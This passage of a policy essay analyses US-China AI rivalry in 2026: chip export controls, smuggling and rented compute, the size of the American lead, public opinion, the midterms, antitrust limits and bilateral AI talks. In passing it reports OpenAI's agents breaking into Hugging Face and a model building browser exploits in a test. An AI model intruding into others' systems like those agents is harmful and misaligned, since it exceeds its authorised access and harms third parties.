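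The threshold for "significant" is equivalent to about 760 H100s, at one data centre or across several that operate as one. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, so the rule covers any rental large enough to train one. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. Morrison Foerster lists no change to the terms for the H200.

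Congress may go further. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, expects it to pass three measures by the end of the year. One would keep Blackwell chips out of China for at least 18 months, so a president could not trade them away. Another would ban exports to China of ASML's immersion machines, the best deep ultraviolet machines.

### Smuggling, renting and copying

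On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), he had never acknowledged this before.

Much of the hearing was about Megaspeed, a company in Singapore. McGuire, who studies Chinese technology at the Council on Foreign Relations, describes how it obtained its chips. Three weeks after the 2023 controls closed off sales to Chinese companies abroad, a new Singaporean entity took ownership of Megaspeed. Four days later Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider, although it had no customers or experience running data centres. It ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then won a large commitment from Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and spent billions on AI chips.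 The purchases needed no licence because the buyer was Singaporean on paper. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it.

In the written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that he believed Nvidia had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a smuggler. He also said that no company could stop smuggling alone. Senators repeatedly asked how many chips Megaspeed had received, but he gave no number. Without that number, nobody outside the investigation can say how much smuggling has narrowed the gap. Smuggled chips could have supplied a few research groups or made up a large share of China's best chips.

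Until a new rule in November, Chinese companies could legally rent restricted chips in foreign data centres. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report citing the South China Morning Post, puts this rented capacity at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Huawei's 1.5 million chips for 2026 would equal about 750,000 H100s if all were its newest model. If these estimates are right, Chinese companies were getting more computing power from rented American chips than from a year of Huawei's production, and the November rule could hurt them more than any earlier tightening of the controls.

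Distillation, or copying a model, requires no controlled hardware from abroad. A developer sends an American model a huge number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. The American company can block suspicious accounts, but customers can open new ones or go through resellers. Distillation saves a follower much of the work of finding out what works. It is less useful for overtaking the leader, because the copier has to wait until the better model is on sale. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) reports that American AI companies moved against distillation in November, while Washington was moving against smuggling and renting.

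### China's countermeasures

China has chokepoints of its own. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths and produces nearly all of its gallium, a metal that some chips need. It banned gallium exports to the United States in December 2024, a day after Washington announced its controls on memory and equipment. In April 2025, in response to American tariffs, it began requiring licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Within weeks, some car factories outside China had to stop production.

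The two governments came closest to a full confrontation that autumn. In late September the United States extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklist. Ten days later China announced rare earth rules that covered foreign products containing as little as 0.1% Chinese material by value, much as American export controls cover foreign goods made with American technology. Trump and Xi met on 30 October, and each side suspended its new measure for a year. Less than six weeks later Trump allowed the H200 sales. China's threat got an American export control suspended, but the order of events doesn't prove that it also led to the chip sales.

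Rare earth deposits are not especially rare, so other countries could eventually replace China as the supplier, as Drezner's account of the 2010 dispute suggests, but refineries and magnet factories take years to build. A large American magnet plant backed by the Defense Department is due to open in 2028, probably before China has its own advanced lithography machines.

China is also trying to rely less on foreign chips. Huawei had sold about 1.5 million of its two main earlier AI chips by the end of March 2026. Hart reports that DeepSeek plans to install 160,000 newer Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia, and that the government is aiming for 9,800 exaflops of AI computing capacity by 2030. If that target assumes 16-bit arithmetic, as Chinese figures usually do, it equals the capacity of roughly 10 million H100s. Nvidia could produce the equivalent of about 15 million H100s in 2026 alone.

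### How long the lead is

Most estimates of the American lead compare test scores. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the time since a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had matched its score 93 days earlier. When Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, the gap was 64 days. The gap grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so an estimate depends heavily on its date.

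The size of the gap also depends on the test. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer gap in cybersecurity, where the leading open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from China's Zhipu. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions but 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. Developers can train for public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private benchmarks are probably the better guide. In November, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, the writer Dan Wang put the American lead at six to nine months.

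All these figures leave out unreleased models. The models that found the weaknesses in encryption were among these, and may be well ahead of anything on sale. Chinese companies have private models too. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that customers could use the model through Moonshot's own service on 23 October, 12 days before the weights came out. Open-weight models are also an imperfect stand-in for Chinese ones, since some Chinese companies keep their models closed. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind by Raschka's measure, even though the United States had the leading models.

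Test scores also don't measure how many copies of a model a country can run. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it launched Kimi K3 in July, because it had run out of computing power. According to Epoch AI's figures in *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. These shares overstate the gap somewhat, because Chinese companies also rent chips abroad.

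For some purposes, a country doesn't need to catch up. In a controlled test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from security patches that had not yet reached users. A model half a year behind can therefore still do serious damage to anyone slow to update.

### How long a pause it would cover

If a leader stops developing AI, a rival that is L months behind and advances at v times the leader's earlier pace will catch up after L/v months. The table applies this formula to Raschka's estimate of the lead, the middle of Barry's range, the top of Wang's range, and 24 months, the longest lead Anthropic hopes better policy could achieve.

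| American lead | Rival at the same pace | Rival at half the pace | Rival 50% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 2 months |
| 6.5 months | 6.5 months | 13 months | 4.3 months |
| 9 months | 9 months | 18 months | 6 months |
| 24 months | 24 months | 48 months | 16 months |

At an unchanged pace, the six-month pause that Amodei once imagined would turn a three-month US lead into a three-month lag. A 6.5-month lead would cover the pause with two weeks to spare. Any of these leads would cover the roughly two months by which Lifland expects Amodei's proposed waiting period to delay the automation of AI research, but none would cover the many years that Lifland thinks are necessary to make the risk very small.

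Export controls affect China's pace as well as the size of the American lead. A pause in American AI development may itself slow China, since a company that learns by copying American models has less to copy once they stop improving. But China could also speed up if its own AI began to do much of its research, or if it smuggled in more chips or rented more abroad.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that measuring the American lead in months leaves out the country's main advantage, computing power, which he estimates at nine times China's. When AI systems do the research, more computing power means more AI researchers and more experiments at once, so the United States could recover lost ground quickly. It could also run many more AI workers in its economy and armed forces. If he is right, a three-month lead understates how long the country could safely slow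 down.

One objection is that China could pool its computing power while American companies keep theirs separate. If the United States had seven times as much computing power as China and five companies shared it equally, each company would have only 1.4 times as much as a single Chinese project that used all of China's. There was no sign of such pooling in 2026.

### Whether the controls help restraint

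People who want a lead so that they can slow down think export controls let them do so without falling behind. The figures on chips support this view. China had the engineers, electricity and money to build far more AI data centres than it has, and a shortage of advanced chips seems to be the main reason it hasn't. The American Enterprise Institute's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) adds that a country considering a slowdown must also work seriously to secure restraint from China in return.

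Critics say the controls speed up Chinese self-reliance. A Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia buys from Huawei instead, and Huawei can spend the revenue on better chips. Huang told the Senate that America is best served when the world builds its AI on American technology, though his company, Nvidia, would also profit from the sales. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee that China is working on every layer of AI, from chips to applications (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, 2026).

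China set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014, eight years before the October 2022 export controls, so selling it more chips now would probably not persuade it to stop building its own industry. Its reported reluctance to buy American chips also suggests this. The effect of a control depends on what it covers. Blocking finished chips gives Huawei customers, but it can make fewer good chips for them if lithography machines are blocked too. A policy that was strict about chips and lax about machines would help Huawei most, which is a reason to think the machine controls do more to preserve the lead.

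The damage that export controls do to negotiations is harder to dismiss. China answered American controls with its own in 2024 and 2025, and its commerce ministry treated Amodei's request for tighter ones as proof of bad faith. A government that believes the United States wants to keep it permanently behind will find it hard to trust an offer to slow down together. Yet the October 2025 truce shows that the two governments can trade export controls away, and without them Washington would have less to offer in return for Chinese restraint. The controls will be worth less in negotiations once China can make its own lithography machines, so an American government that wants to trade them away has a reason to do so before about 2030.

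## What voters and companies will allow

A president who wanted to relax chip controls in exchange for Chinese restraint would have to win support at home. In late 2026 most Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and 40 local votes went against data centres. But the Democratic leaders who won that autumn's elections also wanted to investigate chip sales to China. There was political pressure for restraint at home but also for rivalry with China, which makes it harder to win support for an agreement between the two countries.

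### What people tell pollsters

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 American adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago. NORC drew them from a panel that it recruits by random sampling, and the margin of error is 2.9 percentage points. Sixty-four per cent said AI was developing too fast in the United States, 8% said too slowly, and about a quarter said the pace was right. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said it was too fast.

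The interviews took place on 24–28 September, about two weeks after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay, so some of the alarm may fade. But concern about AI's effect on the environment had grown over the preceding year, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026).

The survey also asked how important various goals should be to the government. About 8 in 10 people thought it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and a similar share thought the same about protecting workers. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), slightly under half thought the same about competing with China, with Republicans more likely than Democrats to say so. But people rated each goal separately, so the answers don't show what they would choose if the goals conflicted.

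Gallup asked a question closer to that in spring 2025, in a survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt that wants the United States to stay ahead. Seventy-nine per cent of adults thought it important for their country to have more advanced AI than other countries, but 80% wanted the government to keep rules for safety and data security even if this slowed development. Only 9% preferred speed with fewer rules. Gallup didn't tell respondents that China would overtake the United States, but opponents of a slowdown would.

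Chinese people seem much more optimistic about AI than Americans or the Dutch. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents said that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans and 36% of the Dutch. Ipsos polls online, and its Chinese respondents are more urban, educated and prosperous than the country as a whole. Censorship may also affect what they have read and what they will tell a pollster. But the gap is so large that these problems probably don't explain all of it.

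European opinion on AI varies. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, half of Italians and half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with only 16% of South Koreans. A European Commission survey published that year found that more than 60% of EU citizens viewed robots and AI at work positively, but 84% thought AI at work needed careful management. Europeans appear to want rules for AI, as Americans do, but to be somewhat less pessimistic about the technology.

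### How much AI matters in the voting booth

People can hold strong opinions about AI but vote on other issues. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) quotes the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan, whose firm asked people after the November elections what had driven their vote. AI came last, at 1%. However, CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) cites exit polls in which more than half of voters said data centres were a major factor.

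The two results probably differ because the questions were different. Most people will name the cost of living if a pollster asks for a single main reason, but many of them will also call data centres important when asked about them specifically, partly because they blame data centres for their electricity bills. Buchanan also asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, and people put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug makers.

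With public opinion like this, politicians can act on AI but don't have to. Few members of Congress will lose votes by supporting a bill on frontier models, or lose their seats over one. Whichever party acts first also has room to win voters' trust. In the AP-NORC survey, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither.

### Why data centres are an easier target than superintelligence

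In the November elections, voters decided 41 local measures on data centres, and the side opposing development won 40. Mills reports that voters approved 27 measures restricting or opposing data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement. In *A generative election*, Merchant (2026) quotes a report that Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter and that Perry, Ohio, put conditions on large operators seeking tax breaks.

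Towns are more likely to hold such votes if residents have already organised against a project, so these places are not a random sample. But national polls also show opposition. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) cites a poll in which 72% opposed an AI data centre in their community, and CBS News found that most Republicans did too.

People worried about electricity bills and water. Younger union members in Michigan feared for the careers they were just beginning, and participants in Buchanan's focus groups described data centres as "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works". Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, thought voters felt the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control, rather than being angry about any one thing AI had done. In the Pennsylvania campaign, the Democrat Paige Cognetti compared AI companies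 to earlier businesses that had "left us with their mess to clean up" (Garekar, 2026, *An unexpected tech issue is driving voter anger in US battleground states*).

The table compares how much three policies would do about the main grievances.

| Grievance | Local data-centre ban | Federal law on safety testing | US–Chinese cap on training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity bills and water | Direct help nearby | None | Some, if companies build fewer data centres |
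| Lost jobs | Almost none | None | Delays losses from future models |
| Harm to children | None | Some, if the tests cover it | None |
| Catastrophic risk | Little | Some | Most, if both sides comply |

Voters have clearer reasons to support a data centre ban than a cap, even though the cap would do more in theory. People who vote against a data centre know what they will get, can see the site, and need only a majority of their neighbours to win. They also give up very little, since they can still use AI that runs in another state. A cap reduces the chance of a disaster that may never happen, and it works only if China keeps its word.

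The coalition could also break up. If data-centre companies had to pay for their own power stations, many people who care mainly about their electricity bills would lose interest. A law on children's chatbots would satisfy some parents. Job losses, by contrast, would probably get worse as AI improves. Mamo himself opposes a national ban on data centres, since some regions want the investment. A dramatic Chinese success could shift opinion abruptly, as Sputnik did.

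Local bans may still slow American AI. Goldman Sachs warned investors after the elections that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of planned American data-centre capacity. If so, towns worried about water and electricity would weaken the country's main advantage over China, its computing power, without any Chinese concession in return. American negotiators can't offer Beijing a limit on data centres that their own voters have already imposed. Companies might also build in friendlier states or abroad, which would leave the towns better off but do little to reduce the risks from AI.

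### The midterms of November 2026

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, puts them ahead by 256 seats to 169 in the House and 55 to 44 in the Senate, with a few races undecided. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, where developers are building many of the centres. Sherrod Brown, the new senator from Ohio, said "I do not work for data centers" in his victory speech (Hendrix, *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech*, 2026).

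AI companies and their investors spent heavily through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a total of $79 million across 68 congressional seats. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its biggest donors. The opposing network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

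Their largest fight was over a Democratic primary in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's frontier AI law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge 2026) gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million, which is more than two-fifths of everything the networks spent on primaries. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not gain an ally.

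The networks were more cautious afterwards. By late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Their ads also often avoided the subject of AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, describes one that praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA" and another that called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior". The sponsors seem to have wanted allies in both parties and to have had little hope of winning votes by defending AI.

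Leading the Future spent heavily on one competitive race, putting $4.8 million behind Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline." Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The effect of AI is hard to separate from the swing to the Democrats. Hashim (2026) writes in the Transformer article *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that the industry's groups did badly while those favouring safety "won big". But Stan cites a tally by Fortune in which most Republicans backed by either network lost, as one would expect if voters were punishing Republicans regardless of who had paid for the ads.

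Assessments of the whole election differ in a similar way. WilmerHale thinks AI "stood out as a newly prominent issue", since candidates of both parties campaigned on jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* goes further, attributing the Democratic victories partly to anxiety about AI and technology. Hashim says it was not "the AI election", because AI decided few votes outside some local races, and Buchanan's poll supports that view. WilmerHale and Hashim could both be right, because WilmerHale is describing what candidates talked about and Hashim is describing what influenced voters.

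Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres, according to the report that Merchant quotes. Many of them won, and they will probably conclude that the message helped. That belief may matter more for policy than whether the advertisements actually won votes.

WilmerHale and Hashim both expect AI to be near the top of the new Congress's agenda. WilmerHale emphasises investigations and advises companies to start preparing, but it also sells help with that preparation. Hashim predicts that Congress will pass a strong law on frontier AI within the first few months of 2027. This is a bold forecast, since it depends on a president who has opposed slowing down. It also appeared in a publication whose main funder supports AI safety work.

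### What can pass

The table shows how many Republican votes Democrats would need for different measures if they kept the seats WilmerHale counted, all voted together and nobody was absent.

| Measure | Votes in the House | Votes in the Senate | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law that the president signs | 218 | 60, to end debate | 5 senators |
| Law that the president vetoes | 290 | 67 | 34 representatives and 12 senators |
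| Treaty that the president submits | None | 67 | 12 senators |
| Agreement that the president makes alone | None | None | None |

Revell (2026), in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, names the presidential veto as the main limit on the new Democratic majority. Democrats could realistically win the five Republican senators they need to end a filibuster, but overriding a veto would take 34 Republican representatives and 12 Republican senators, which is unrealistic unless public anger grows a good deal. Hashim thinks Trump might sign a bill that would have been unthinkable a year earlier, because he hates losing and may blame the advisers who led him into the midterm defeat. Companies may also soften their opposition as they prepare for a possible Democratic president.

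The most restrictive proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The libertarian magazine Reason complained that it would criminalise today's AI. In November, Casar said that a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI was a priority for the next Congress. That ban would directly restrict the leading companies' research, but voters worried about their electricity bills have no particular reason to care about it.

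Anthropic's own bill is much milder. Politico published a confidential draft in October 2026. Outside evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress, The Next Web reported. A government would struggle to prove imminent danger from a system that even its developers don't fully understand, so it might rarely use this power in time.

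Hashim expects Congress to go beyond the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. He predicts that it will require tests and government approval for the most powerful models. Such a law would delay dangerous releases, but developers could keep making larger models unless it also covered training and internal use.

Congress can investigate without the president's consent. WilmerHale expects questions about the military's use of AI, the independence of the government's model-testing centre and export decisions on advanced chips. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) quotes Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker of the House, promising a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" into Nvidia and the Commerce Department. Members who want to restrain AI companies at home can use the same hearings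 to demand tighter controls on China.

### The states and the fight over federal override

Some states have passed the kind of AI laws that Congress has not. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to report incidents within 72 hours. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. An Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require annual independent audits from 2028, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as the first such requirement in any state.

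These laws require companies to disclose more, but none of them limits how powerful a model can be. A state that imposed a limit alone would risk driving developers elsewhere, and the US Constitution bars states from making treaties.

Companies want Congress to replace state AI laws with one national standard, but so far it hasn't. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president can't repeal state laws by order. Anthropic's draft would also have overridden some state laws, but the company said after the leak that the wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

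A federal override of state AI laws is the most valuable thing Congress could offer the companies, so it could become the basis of a deal that trades strict national rules for fewer state ones. But Congress might cancel the state laws and replace them with something weaker. Supporters of regulation have less reason to accept such a bargain after the elections, so Hashim expects any override to be narrow.

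### What companies can agree to, and refuse

Companies, as well as politicians, are an obstacle to a slowdown. ABC News points out that the leading companies could slow down whenever they liked, but that competition has driven much of their progress. Each therefore wants the others to slow down too, and American law makes a joint slowdown hard to arrange.

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay appeared, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The subscribers allege, according to the Associated Press, that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement when they publicly supported slowing AI development. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, and customers who win a case under it can collect three times their losses.

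The subscribers will have to show that an agreement existed. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) the Supreme Court held that a complaint can't rest only on companies having behaved alike. Executives who say similar things in public may think alike, and each company can decide on its own to let in outside evaluators. A joint limit on how fast models improve would be much riskier legally, even if the motive was safety. In 1978 the Court rejected a professional society's ban on competitive bidding among engineers. The society had argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court held that antitrust law does not allow competitors to decide that competition itself is harmful.

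A law that required every company to slow down would avoid most of this problem, since the companies would be obeying the government. Amodei asked only for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. When the US Chamber of Commerce consulted antitrust experts in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would reassure companies that the government won't sue, but private customers still could.

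A company that refuses a government request also takes a risk. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government rejected any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of defence work. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

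The dispute was about how the military may use AI, not about slowing its development. But it shows other companies what can happen to a company that refuses, and the majority's reasoning could apply more widely, because every developer can influence its models and must be able to in order to make them safe. Customers may now sue companies that cooperate with one another, and the government may punish companies that set conditions. Both pressures make it safer for a company to keep building and let someone else set the limits.

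### China's politics

Chinese leaders worry about unrest even though they don't face competitive elections, and they rely on local officials and companies to carry out their decisions. The Communist Party's strongest demand is control over information. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and companies must pass a security assessment before offering many of these services to the public.

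The regulator loosened even these rules after companies and academics objected. The draft had required a chatbot's output to be true and accurate. The final version required only effective measures to improve accuracy, and exempted models that a company doesn't offer to the public. The regulator therefore checks what Chinese people can read, but has much less authority over a model that a company uses only to improve its next model. A limit on self-improving AI would need new rules, although the Party could impose them faster than Congress could.

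Chinese officials also worry about jobs, especially with so many young people out of work. In 2024 taxi drivers in Wuhan complained that Baidu's driverless cars were taking their customers. In December 2025 Beijing's labour authorities publicised a case in which arbitrators ruled that a company had illegally dismissed a worker whose job AI had taken over. The government also wants AI throughout the economy by 2030, so it has to encourage automation while discouraging the layoffs that make automation profitable. Concern about jobs could slow the spread of AI in offices and factories, but it gives Beijing little reason to limit research on frontier models.

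Local officials in China, however, are promoted partly for economic growth, and many have subsidised the same fashionable industries. In July 2025 Xi Jinping asked whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and electric cars. That spring, *MIT Technology Review* had reported that developers announced more than 500 data-centre projects in 2023 and 2024, and that by some Chinese estimates up to 80% of the new computing capacity stood idle.

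Putnam's warning about involuntary defection applies to China too, because Beijing could sign a cap in good faith and still struggle to make the provinces comply. In 2017 the central government shut illegal steel furnaces that local officials had tolerated for years. The furnaces had an annual capacity of about 140 million tonnes, much of it missing from official statistics. A large hidden training run would be harder to arrange than a hidden furnace, since advanced chips are much scarcer than the scrap metal those furnaces used.

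The Chinese Communist Party can discipline the country's technology companies. It halted the stock market listing of Ant Group in 2020 and fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) in 2021. The campaign frightened investors, and in February 2025 Xi Jinping met the heads of large technology companies, including Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, to encourage them. China's leaders need these companies for growth and for independence from American suppliers, so they will be reluctant to hold them back again. Some companies would also lose from better relations with Washington. Huawei, for example, has a commercial reason to dislike an agreement that ends American export controls.

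### Selling an accord in both capitals

A ban on using AI to make biological weapons is the easiest item on Amodei's list. It is where the American and Chinese win-sets (the terms each government could get accepted at home) overlap most. No important company or region in either country makes money from using AI this way, and an American president could agree to the ban without Congress.

The two sides are further apart on capping training runs or limiting self-improvement. A president could promise China either one, but would probably need a law, and therefore at least 60 votes in the Senate, to bind American companies for long. China would presumably want access to better chips in return, but Congress is planning to ban the sale of Blackwell chips to China. A ban might help an American negotiator hold out for better terms, but it could also leave the negotiator with nothing Beijing wants.

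China would also have to consider how long an American promise would last. President Obama made the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran without a treaty vote, and Trump abandoned it three years later. A treaty would be more durable, but the Senate might not approve one. It rejected a ban on nuclear tests in 1999. In 2010 it approved New START, an arms control treaty with Russia, by 71 votes to 26, with 13 Republicans in favour. To win them over, Obama promised more than $85 billion over ten years to modernise the nuclear weapons complex. Senators might likewise demand more money for military AI, or tighter controls on whatever an AI treaty left out, in return for approving it, and China could reasonably question what it would gain.

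Trump might find it easier than a Democrat would to get 12 Republican senators to support a treaty, because the senators would have less to fear from their own voters. He would have to change his mind first, since he has argued that slowing down would help China. That is also the most useful argument for American opponents of a cap, and a serious Chinese offer of matching limits would weaken it more than another poll or election would. The Chinese officials and scholars behind the warning in *Qiushi* might gain from an American offer, as Schmidt gained from foreign pressure at Bonn, if it didn't look like another attempt to keep China behind.

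## What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI and to open a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The US government also says the two presidents agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. None of these agreements limits what companies in either country may build.

### From Geneva to Washington

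The two governments first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, with both delegations led by diplomats and security officials. They held no second round before the Biden administration ended. The administration did get one result in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the statement.

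The United States had already made the same commitment with Britain and France in 2022, so it gave up nothing new, but China had not joined them. The statement does not cover AI systems that might warn a leader of an incoming attack or recommend a response, and neither side offered a way to check that the other was complying.

When Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping set up a Board of Investment and a Board of Trade, which manages trade in goods that raise no security concerns, according to Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). AI did not get its own forum until September, and even that month one seemed unlikely. On 14 September Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president, and China's foreign ministry called the American debate "fear-mongering". In Forlini (2026), *Trump, Xi are unlikely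 to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, Paul Triolo said any agreement was "a long way" off because the two sides had no common baseline on which models to test or how.

The talks on AI began through trade negotiations. On 20 September the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in New York. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that they discussed AI during a day of economic consultations. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Four days later Trump and Xi met at the White House.

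### Two accounts of the September summit

Each government published its own account of the results. The White House released a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September. The State Council published China's account, a numbered list, the next day, and it also appeared in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

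| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence" (SI), which it says both sides agreed to use | "AI", with no mention of an agreed name |
| Dialogue | The countries "established" it | The countries "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
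| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |
| Rare earths | Work continues on American concerns about shortages | No mention |

The accounts agree on substance but use different names, probably because Trump prefers "super intelligence", which the White House now uses for AI in general. The difference could cause trouble if the two governments ever drafted a binding text, because a lawyer could read the term in its older sense and argue that it didn't cover an accident with a much weaker system.

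Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it isn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Neither account mentions an office to run the channel, a deadline for warnings or a requirement that companies report incidents to their own government. New York's new law, by comparison, gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the state.

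Two events of 2026 show how much depends on the definition of "incident". In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which many Chinese developers use. American officials might reasonably have warned Beijing, or decided that the attack was a matter for two companies and the police. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in encryption are a harder case. China would have wanted to know about them, but a full warning would have given it a method of attack and revealed which of its own systems American spies could read. Even a report of a simple accident can reveal how capable a country's models are and how badly its companies guard them, so both governments will be tempted to define the term narrowly.

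### What Bessent added in November

Bessent described the dialogue in more detail on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. The two governments would exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and warn each other of serious incidents, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). He also spoke of keeping human judgement in place but made no commitment to slow AI development.

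The exchange on testing is the most useful part, because it addresses the gap Triolo had identified. If both countries learned to run similar tests of, for example, whether a model can help with biological weapons, they could later argue about results instead of methods. The exchange is also the part most likely to worry security officials, since a good test of whether a model can attack power grids includes a fair amount of information about how to do so.

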